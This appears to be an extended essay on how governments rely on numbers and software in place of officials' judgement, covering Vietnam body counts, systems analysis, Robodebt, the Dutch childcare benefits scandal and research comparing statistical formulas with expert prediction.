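The Vietnam War had no stable front line, so American commanders and officials measured progress by counting such things as enemy soldiers killed, weapons captured and villages under government control. Robert McNamara, defence secretary until early 1968, had made his name by introducing quantitative management at the Ford Motor Company and then at the Pentagon.

The count of enemy dead mattered most to the strategy of attrition pursued by General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in the country. He hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. In any month,

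change in enemy strength = new soldiers − losses.

Suppose the enemy gains 10,000 soldiers in a month and American units report killing 12,000. The enemy appears to have shrunk by 2,000. If a third of the reported dead were civilians or did not exist, the enemy actually lost 8,000 soldiers and grew by 2,000. Officials who relied on the reports would wrongly think they were winning.

Units had strong reasons to report high body counts, since commanders compared units and promoted officers partly on the results. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed army generals who had held command in Vietnam, and most of those who replied said units often inflated the count. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported killing almost 11,000 enemy soldiers in the Mekong Delta but captured only about 750 weapons. The army's inspector general later estimated that the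 dead included several thousand civilians.

Hannah Arendt's essay *Lying in Politics* (1971) discusses the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of how the United States entered and fought the Vietnam War. She wrote that the "problem-solvers" in government "did not judge; they calculated". For example, they assigned percentages to the possible results of a policy, as if a government could accept a small chance of general war because success was more likely. Arendt thought officials could not trade off so grave a risk in a calculation. She also criticised them for ignoring accurate reports from their own intelligence services, which is a different fault, because careful calculation also requires attention to the facts.

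Historians have since given more weight to the neglect of the facts. In *Choosing War* (1999), Fredrik Logevall shows that President Johnson and his senior advisers doubted they could win when they expanded the war in 1965, so no favourable calculation had misled them. They went ahead largely to protect their own credibility and that of the United States. In *No Sure Victory* (2011), Gregory Daddis found that the army collected huge quantities of data besides body counts, but that these did little to guide strategy. Its main difficulty was deciding which measures were useful for judging progress.

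The Pentagon's own systems analysts had also raised doubts. In 1967 their office told McNamara that the enemy began most of the fighting and could therefore limit its own losses, however many troops the United States sent. This was a good argument against attrition, and Arendt's description would seem to cover the people who made it. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven, who had run the office, and K. Wayne Smith argued that the war had suffered from too little systematic analysis. They had an interest in saying so, but the office's 1967 advice supports their claim.

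Numbers had clearer effects at lower levels, where staff used them to choose targets. From 1967 American advisers regularly assessed thousands of hamlets under the Hamlet Evaluation System. In a later version, a computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a score and rounded it to one of five grades, from A for the most secure to E for the least. Planners saw only the grade. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín recalculated the scores and compared hamlets just above and below the cutoffs between grades. These hamlets were nearly identical, so any large difference in what happened to them next was probably due to the grade.

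Dell and Querubín found that American forces directed heavier bombing at hamlets whose security scores fell just below a rounding threshold, and that the bombing strengthened the communist insurgency there. Planners had treated an arbitrary cut-off as a real difference in security. Arendt's charge therefore fits the selection of targets better than it fits the decision to go to war.

### Quade's pitfalls and the defence of the method

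Edward Quade of RAND had warned against many of these mistakes before the California studies began, and Hoos cites his 1964 list of pitfalls in her own criticism. He warned that analysts may become more interested in the model than in the world, force a complicated problem into a shape they can calculate, or use impressive mathematics to disguise poor work. He also warned them against spending too little time formulating the problem and neglecting whatever they could not measure. Quade did not rule out social problems, and in *Systems Analysis* he mentioned California's welfare system as a possible subject. But in *The Systems Approach and Public Policy* (1969), he called for such work to be supported by interdisciplinary research, which the California teams largely lacked.

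Defenders can therefore say that the aerospace companies broke their own profession's rules. Hoos partly agreed, allowing that the first studies might be an instance of "poor workmanship" and that analysts might learn to take social and political considerations into account. A later experiment gives some support to this hope. The California Four Cities Program tested whether aerospace technology could help city governments, and Congress's auditor, the GAO (1975), found that it generally met its objectives but that its benefits were difficult to measure.

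Bad systems analysis is hard to correct when it is applied to social problems. An air force can refuse to buy another missile if the first one misses its target, but a state that orders a study of crime has no comparable test. According to Hoos, a company fulfilled its contract by delivering the report on time, and Quade himself admitted that analysts had no generally accepted idea of what made an analysis good. Officials therefore could not easily tell a careful study from a careless one, and a company that had done careless work could still cite its report when it bid for the next contract.

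A Dutch study from the 1970s shows that good analysts could handle a disputed public policy question. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Netherlands planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary. Fishermen and environmentalists objected that a dam would destroy the estuary's shellfish beds and wildlife. In 1975 RAND and the Dutch public works agency began to compare three options: the dam, a barrier whose gates would close only during storms, and an open estuary with higher dikes around it.

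The analysts listed each option's effects on flood risk, cost, wildlife, fishing and jobs separately, in tables they called scorecards, rather than adding them together. Ministers and members of parliament could see that no option was best in every respect, and had to decide for themselves how much the estuary was worth. In 1976 parliament chose the storm barrier, although it cost far more than the dam. The barrier opened ten years later.

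RAND's analysts used objectives, alternatives, costs and models, as Quade had taught, but they left the final criterion to elected politicians. This suggests most of the failures in California came from bad practice, which could continue because no one tested it. The method itself goes wrong when analysts supply a single measure for ends that people still dispute, as commanders did with the body count.

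A scorecard suits a choice that a parliament makes once, but politicians cannot weigh each of the thousands of benefit claims an office decides every week.

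## When officials' discretion moves into software

Legislators leave most of that weighing to the officials who handle the claims. They have discretion, the authority to use judgement within limits set by law or an employer. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that such officials make policy as well as carry it out. He was writing about social workers, police officers, teachers and others who deal with the public directly and decide who receives help or a penalty. Their rules never cover every case, and they lack the time to consider each one fully, so they develop routines. If the police on a certain road never stop anyone driving less than 10 kilometres an hour over the limit, the limit in practice is 10 kilometres an hour above the posted one.

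The Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that the discretion Lipsky had found among counter staff had moved, in some large agencies, to the people who designed the software. Officials there no longer decided individual cases.

### What officials do with discretion

Before 1990, several officials could consider the circumstances of a Dutch driver caught speeding. The police officer who stopped him could give him just a warning. If he refused to pay a fine, a public prosecutor could drop the case or reduce the sum, for example because a road sign was missing, and a judge made the final decision. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. From then on, a camera usually photographed the number plate and a computer sent a fine that depended only on the speed. The driver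 could still appeal to the prosecutor, but according to Bovens and Zouridis the law no longer allowed a lower fine for a missing sign.

When officials decided cases themselves, they could show mercy and make allowances for hard cases, such as a father driving a choking child to hospital. People who handle cases one at a time also catch errors that nobody predicted. A clerk who reads that a supermarket cashier earned $52,000 in a fortnight will suspect that somebody typed her annual salary into the wrong box.

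How officers treated a driver depended partly on the impression he made at the roadside. They ticketed people who looked as if a warning would not bother them, so an officer who disliked young men or foreigners could act on that prejudice. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), a study based on eight months in an American child-welfare agency, divides discretion into professional expertise, value judgements and rules of thumb. A caseworker may use all three in a single visit without being able to say which one led to her decision, so a manager can't easily keep the expertise and remove the prejudice.

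### How automation ended arbitrary student grants

Dutch student grants are a good example of what automation can put right. For decades, officials at the education ministry decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. The ministry saw a grant more as a favour than a right. The officials knew many of their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

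The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Standard letters required standard categories of decision, and sorting applicants into those categories required standard questions. Automating each step therefore required more rules at the step before. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and an official pressed a button to accept or reject it. A 1986 law then set out the whole assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered an application only if the student objected.

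The computer had no information about who had come by car, and its form had no box for sewing. Students who gave the same answers now got the same grant. This was partly due to the 1986 law, whose detailed rules clerks could have applied by hand. Students also complained a great deal about the new agency, and its managers admitted that it had concentrated on processing forms and overlooked the people sending them.

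Bovens and Zouridis cite Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that decisions in similar agencies followed the law much better when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of a decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. An office partway through automating its work may therefore make more errors than one that has finished.

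### The discretion of designers

Bovens and Zouridis call an agency where officials mostly enter data and confirm the computer's results a "screen-level bureaucracy". In a "system-level bureaucracy", nobody handles individual cases unless someone complains. The software's designers still have to decide what vague terms mean and which records to link. For example, the designers of the student-grant software chose one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it. Members of parliament may never learn that the designers had a choice.

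The two scholars wanted parliament to check how agencies translate laws into software, and wanted agencies to publish their decision trees. They also recommended hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the ordinary rules when applying them would be plainly unjust.

They limited their argument to agencies that apply detailed laws to thousands of similar cases, and left out work such as teaching and nursing. Even within those limits, they were too optimistic in writing that technology had "virtually" perfected the implementation of the law. Software applies the rules its designers give it, and in Australia those rules did not match the law.

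### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits had to report their income for each fortnight. The government compared these reports with income figures from the tax office. When the two did not match, staff investigated whether the person had been overpaid, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

In 2015 the Department of Human Services automated this work under a scheme that people came to call Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how it worked:

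1. The department took a person's income for some period from the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights in that period.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported.
3. If the figures differed in a way that suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference.
4. If she did not provide enough information, the department decided that she owed a debt of a stated amount.
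5. The department then collected the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing while on benefits for the next 13. She correctly reports zero income for every fortnight on benefits. Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000 = 26,000 dollars, and averaging gives

26,000 / 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

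The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified example, the full benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. Someone earning 1,000 dollars a fortnight would lose (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450 dollars and receive only 100. The department would therefore claim that it had overpaid this woman, who owes nothing, by 450 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in total.

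The calculation leaves out when she earned the money. Another woman might have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, claimed benefits for half the year and reported no income. Her annual total would be the same, and she really would owe 5,850 dollars. No rule that uses only the annual total can distinguish between the two women, just as no rule using the rent fund's form could distinguish between Ortiz and Hale.

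Averaging does not always create a false debt. Under the same benefit rules, if a man is on benefits all year and always earns between 100 and 1,200 dollars a fortnight, averaging gives the right total, because his benefit falls at a steady rate across that range. Averaging goes wrong when it treats earnings from before or after a spell on benefits as if they were earned during it, or when pay swings between nothing and a lot. This is common among people who claim benefits. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by someone who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, points out that students are especially likely to have uneven incomes, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

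The department already had better evidence than the average in the woman's own fortnightly reports. The scheme used those reports only to find a mismatch, which it then counted against her. She could overturn the debt with payslips, but some people had to find proof from as long as seven years earlier. If she had moved house and never saw the letter, her silence had the same effect as admitting the debt. A member of staff looking at the same mismatch could have phoned her employer or closed the case because the evidence was too weak, but the automated process had no outcome for inconclusive evidence.

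The government had legal warnings before the scheme started. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had pointed out in late 2014 that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law, but by early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. The proposal did not mention income averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly from this scheme.

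Removing the investigators let the government raise debts much faster. According to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the rate rose from 20,000 debts a year when people made the decisions to 20,000 a week under Robodebt. By November 2019 the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court, and had collected about $751 million of it. Carney, relying on the royal commission, puts the number of people at 526,000, presumably because the two counts include different debts.

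Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who had discretion to reconsider benefit decisions, did notice the error and ruled against Robodebt in about 210 cases. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its reasons. The government never appealed, because a ruling at the next level would have been public and could have ended the whole scheme. The tribunal's rulings covered only about one debt in 2,000, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income.

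Deanna Amato, one of the people affected, won a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. The court's order, which the government had agreed to, treated her debt as legally irrational because an average is not evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The royal commission later called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

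The government settled a class action in 2021 for about 112 million dollars. The royal commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two claimants used them to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to 548.5 million dollars more, including 475 million in compensation. Justice Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

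Even the compensation involves a choice between a rule and individual judgement. Many people who repaid an unlawful debt can accept a fixed 1,750 dollars without proving any loss. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more but requires evidence. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by July 2028.

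### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Clerks could have averaged incomes by hand, so the software may not be to blame for much of this. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal provides a test, because people made many of the harmful decisions. For years, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare allowances, treated parents as fraudsters over small mistakes or mere suspicion, ruining tens of thousands of families. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee's report, described the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

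Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs. If a mother could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority could take back the entire allowance. Suppose care costs 10,000 euros a year, the allowance covers 9,000, and she must pay 1,000. If she can prove that she paid 900 but not the remaining 100, she has to return all 9,000. The law had no hardship clause that an official could use to help her. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could take proportionality into account.

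Officials also stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents used. In 2017, the National Ombudsman condemned the officials' treatment of 232 such families.

Software played a smaller part. From 2013 the authority used a statistical score to choose applications for staff to check, and applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff were not told why the software had picked a case. This may have encouraged them to assume the worst, but they still made the decisions. The all-or-nothing rule was just as harsh on parents whom the authority had selected in other ways.

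Australian law required the department to use actual income, so an official who followed the law carefully would have avoided the false debts. A Dutch official who followed the law as the courts then interpreted it would still have ruined the family. Returning decisions to officials would therefore have done far more good in Australia than in the Netherlands, where officials first needed the rule to be changed or permission to depart from it.

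Both governments wanted to catch cheats and expected claimants to prove that they had done nothing wrong, which a government can do without computers. Carney cites the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, who attributes failures of this kind partly to political pressure for strict conditions on benefits and to a lack of legal aid. In Australia, automation mainly increased the number of false debts. If staff had needed to examine each case, the government could not have raised false debts nearly as fast, and more of its employees would have seen that the figures made no sense.

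### The rule against fettering discretion

Courts in Britain, Australia and other common-law countries have long objected when officials refuse to use discretion that a statute gives them. An official with discretion may follow a policy, but she must stay willing to depart from it in a particular case. Lawyers say an official who refuses to consider an exception has "fettered" her discretion.

*British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970) concerned a British ministry that could give grants for new equipment but refused them for any item costing less than 25 pounds. British Oxygen had spent more than 4 million pounds on gas cylinders that cost about 20 pounds each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the policy because a ministry with a great many applications almost has to have one. But it said officials must listen to anyone with something new to say.

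Karen Green, a school leaver from Tasmania, won a related case in Australia. She had looked for work and applied for unemployment benefit, but under the department's manual, school leavers did not count as unemployed until the summer holidays ended. In *Green v Daniels* (1977), Justice Stephen of the High Court held that the manual could not replace the conditions in the statute, and that officials had to consider whether Green herself met them.

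Her case shows that officials can fetter their discretion with a paper manual, but software makes this more likely because applicants cannot argue with it. An agency can stay within the rule by letting software approve the clear cases and sending the rest to an official who is allowed to make exceptions.

The rule against fettering discretion protects only discretion that the law has granted. If a statute fixes the fine for a given speed, officials have no discretion to fetter. Legislators can also abolish discretion, as the Dutch did for speeding. The rule would not have been the best argument against Robodebt, because the department never had discretion to replace actual income with an average.

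The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the Australian government's bills, tells departments in *Automated decision making* (2025) that Senate committees will ask whether software might fetter discretionary decisions, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. Its updated *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) adds that legislation must expressly authorise a system before the system makes administrative decisions under it.

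### Pintarich and the meaning of a decision

Automation also raises the question of whether anyone has made a decision. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1,157,000 dollars, including about 335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. After speaking to Pintarich, an official typed some details into a program that generated letters from templates, but he did not read the letter before it went out. The tax office agreed in the letter to accept 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that it described as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

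In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the three judges split. All of them thought Pintarich had given the letter its natural meaning, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had not made up his mind about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority. The letter was therefore not a decision, and the tax office was free to make one later.

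Justice Kerr disagreed. Departments already used software to make decisions without human thought, he wrote, so the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the official was acting within the normal practices of the office and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. He compared the case to that of an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it unread. In his view, that official could not later deny having made a decision. Kerr also pointed out that the bank might not have lent the money without the letter. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

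Kerr's approach suits automated systems better. If every decision needs a mental process, a refusal sent by fully automated software might not count as a decision, and the person refused might have nothing to challenge. A department could also go back on a favourable letter by showing that nobody had thought about it. The government got out of an agreement in Pintarich's case because no official had considered it, even though it insisted on debts under Robodebt that had not been considered by an official either.

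The majority's ruling may not reach that far, because it concerned one power in tax law and a letter that a person had started. Parliament can also legislate that a computer's output counts as an agency's decision, as it has for the registration of business names. The majority thought cases like Pintarich's would be rare, but Kerr doubted this because people and software increasingly share the work.

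Carney describes a similar problem with software that contributes to a decision before the final step. Australian courts generally review only final decisions, so an unemployed person cannot appeal against her result from the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a secret formula that determines how much help she gets in finding work. Yet that help may affect whether she can meet the conditions for keeping her benefit. Carney would let her appeal, but he would not extend the same right to people whom software selects for a fraud investigation, because being selected by software harms them no more than being selected by an investigator.

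### Reform in Australia

The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Departments would have to tell people in plain language when they use automation, give them a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also recommended a body to oversee the systems. In September 2026 the government was still consulting on its framework, whereas European Union law already restricts decisions made solely by computer.

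Reform of appeals has gone further. In 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the one that had ruled against Robodebt in private. The new tribunal can publish anonymised reasons for important rulings, and its president must inform ministers of recurring problems. Carney thinks that individuals again have adequate remedies, but that these work too slowly against a system that can produce 20,000 wrong debts a week. He also doubts that a government seeking savings would test such a scheme in public first.

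iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the attorney-general would lead work on the framework. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill of her own to put the commission's recommendations into law. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. The government was unlikely to support it, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), because it was preparing its own safeguards.

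Barlow's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, by contrast, describes another bill that would let software exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled people. It reports that this is believed to be a first for Australian legislation. Such express authority would answer the objection that a department had automated a decision without permission, but it would not ensure that the software could take in the facts on which a good decision depends.

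Giving officials discretion by law is not enough either, if nobody changes the software. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, unemployed people can lose their benefits for missing appointments or failing to look for work. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a person's payments, but the responsible department did not update its system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman described the failure in an August 2025 report subtitled *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*. That December the department promised that public servants would always be involved in such penalties. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported on 20 October that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week, more than two years after the department began suspending them. The department said it was making the necessary changes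 to its software and improving staff training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

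## Whether formulas decide better than people

Leaving discretion with officials helps the public only if officials use it well. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the experts have seldom done better. Anyone who wants to remove human judgement from a system can start from this evidence.

### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota asked how best to turn facts about a person into a prediction. In what he called the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over and forms an opinion. In the statistical method, a clerk puts the facts into an equation or looks up the answer in a table. Meehl was comparing only ways of combining the facts, so they could come from anywhere, including an interviewer's impressions.

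In the earliest study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons, as Grove and Meehl (1996) describe in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Grove and Meehl report that prison psychiatrists, who had made their own predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and that they left many cases undecided.

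Later studies gave the experts more information. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus further tests, an eight-page form about the student's background, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

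In a 1941 study of 343 schizophrenic patients, a scale that combined 30 ratings correctly predicted the result of electroshock therapy for about 81 per cent of them, compared with about 45 per cent for the psychiatric staff. Some of the ratings were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. The scale therefore still relied on psychiatrists' judgement for the ratings, and replaced it only in combining them into a prediction.

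By 1954 there were about 20 comparisons of this kind, and the statistical method had equalled or beaten the experts in all of them.

### The evidence from 136 studies

William Grove and four colleagues later searched for every such study published in English since the 1920s, and in 2000 they published their full analysis of the combined results. The 136 studies covered medical diagnosis, success in training, violence, bankruptcy and other subjects. Grove's team excluded any study in which the formula used information that the experts lacked. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula.

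Grove and his colleagues counted a win only when one method beat the other by at least as much as being right 60 per cent of the time beats being right 50 per cent of the time. By this standard the formulas won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The experts' eight wins had no obvious feature in common, and the experts' training and experience made little or no difference. A smaller analysis from 2006, which Recht summarises, found that statistical methods did better on 52 per cent of 48 predictions and experts did better on 10 per cent.

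Grove and Meehl argue that when a formula and an expert are equally accurate, this should count in favour of the formula, since it usually costs less. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further, suggesting that experts would sometimes do better to give their cases to a clever eight-year-old with a simple formula and follow the child's answer.

Doctors have done better in some later comparisons. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded, from a limited number of studies, that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' own judgement. In general, rules that missed fewer sick patients also ruled out disease in fewer people. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a case compared with testing or treating someone who is well.

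### Why crude formulas do well

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even formulas with badly chosen weights often beat professional judgement. The psychologist Robyn Dawes studied graduate students whom his own department at the University of Oregon had admitted. He used their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges to predict how the faculty would rate them a few years later. He put the three measures on a common scale and added them up with equal weights.

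The sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's assessments had a correlation of 0.19, but that figure came from only 23 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee was also at a disadvantage because the study could not include the applicants the committee had rejected, some perhaps correctly.

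Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan strengthened the case by comparing people with three kinds of formula across several studies. The first copied the weights that each person seemed to be using. The second used random weights, but the researchers decided in advance whether each fact should count for or against. The third used equal weights. The table gives the average correlation between the actual outcomes and the predictions made by people and by each kind of formula.

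| Prediction | People | Copied weights | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A formula that copied a person's weights predicted better than the person did, because it applied them the same way every time. The people predicting grades were graduate students with no special expertise, but 29 clinical psychologists made the predictions about neurosis and psychosis, and only five of them beat a formula that used equal weights.

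Weights matter less than one might expect. Suppose X and Y are unrelated test scores on the same scale. One formula counts X double and the other counts Y double, giving 2X + Y and X + 2Y. The correlation between their results is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8.

The two formulas therefore rank people in much the same order. Fitted weights can even do worse than equal ones when the researcher has too few cases, because the fitted weights then reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes thought a researcher might need 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula to make fitted weights worth using.

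Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did.

In another study, 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and predicted which would go bankrupt within three years. On average, their predictions were correct for 74 per cent of the firms. Dawes pointed out that using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave correct predictions for 80 per cent, and that only nine officers did better. He may have overstated the ratio's accuracy by choosing it after the results were known, but the comparison still raises the question of how much the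 officers' judgement added.

Dawes also thought that using formulas was more ethical. He had overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her based on "mere numbers", without an interview. He replied that her grades represented three and a half years of work, whereas an interviewer would have judged her in half an hour. If a department admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it must reject someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

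### Noise

Formulas also give the same answer to the same facts, while people often do not. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. A court's judges are noisy if some are harsh and others lenient, so that the result depends on who hears the case, whereas they are biased if they are all too harsh.

Noise makes predictions less accurate even when the errors cancel out on average. Statisticians often measure error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, which gives

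average squared error = bias² + noise².

A formula that is consistently wrong can still be more accurate than judges who are right on average. Suppose that 30 per cent of defendants with a certain record fail to return to court. One judge puts their risk at 20 per cent and another at 40. Their estimates average 30, so together they have no bias, but each is wrong by 10 points, which gives an average squared error of 10² = 100. A formula that always gives 37 per cent is biased, but it is wrong by only 7 points, so its squared error is 7² = 49.

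*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared New York City bail judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, so they had similar cases. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer. A defendant's chance of going to jail therefore depended partly on which judge heard the case.

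A bad formula would remove this variation just as a good one would. Software that jailed everyone, for example, would eliminate it entirely. The case for a formula therefore also depends on whether it identifies the right people to jail.

### The bail study

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In New York, where Kleinberg and colleagues studied these decisions, the law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Their study, published in its final form in 2018, mainly tested whether a computer could identify the defendants who would fail to appear.

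The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 whose cases had reached this point. They set some aside and used about 444,000 to build a statistical score. The score combined the results of many small decision trees, each designed to correct the errors of the ones before. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier failures to appear, but not race. The researchers then tested the score on about 111,000 other cases.

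Judges had released about half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the score ranked as riskiest. Of that half, 56 per cent failed to appear in court, compared with 15 per cent of all released defendants.

This was not enough to show that the computer was better, because nobody knew what the jailed defendants would have done if the judges had released them. Suppose judges jail everyone they see with gang tattoos because such people often fail to appear in court. The computer would then learn how young defendants behave only from those without tattoos. Because its records don't mention tattoos, it might recommend releasing many young defendants who have them and would never come back.

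The researchers partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose behaviour after release was known, and asked which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. Compared with that group, the next most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and had 9.9 per cent fewer failures to appear. Jailing the defendants with the highest risk scores first would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 2.8 points. An increase of 6.6 points would have cut failures to appear by 20.1 per cent. The stricter judges had jailed many low-risk people while releasing others at much higher risk.

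This comparison would be unfair if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting things like tattoos, because the people they released would then have been safer than their records suggested. The researchers checked this by using those people to predict how defendants released by stricter judges would behave, and the predictions were about right.

To estimate the effect of letting the score rank everyone, the researchers also had to simulate releasing some people whom judges had jailed. They assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the courts could have cut failures to appear by 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or kept the number of failures the same while reducing the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 per cent, a fall of about 42 per cent.

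They then tried the worst case for the missing outcomes, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. The estimated gains fell but were still substantial, at about 14 per cent fewer failures to appear or 19 per cent fewer people in jail.

The score also reduced arrests for violent crimes, and the share of jailed defendants from racial or ethnic minorities changed little, from 88.9 to 90.1 per cent. These results matter because judges might have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly. The researchers report that other versions of the score could reduce both racial disparities and failures to appear.

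Kleinberg and colleagues also built a program to predict each decision the judges would make, and the program decided better than they did. Dawes got the same result by copying people's weights. The judges had seen things that were not in the records, such as a defendant's manner or clothes, but on average these seem to have misled them.

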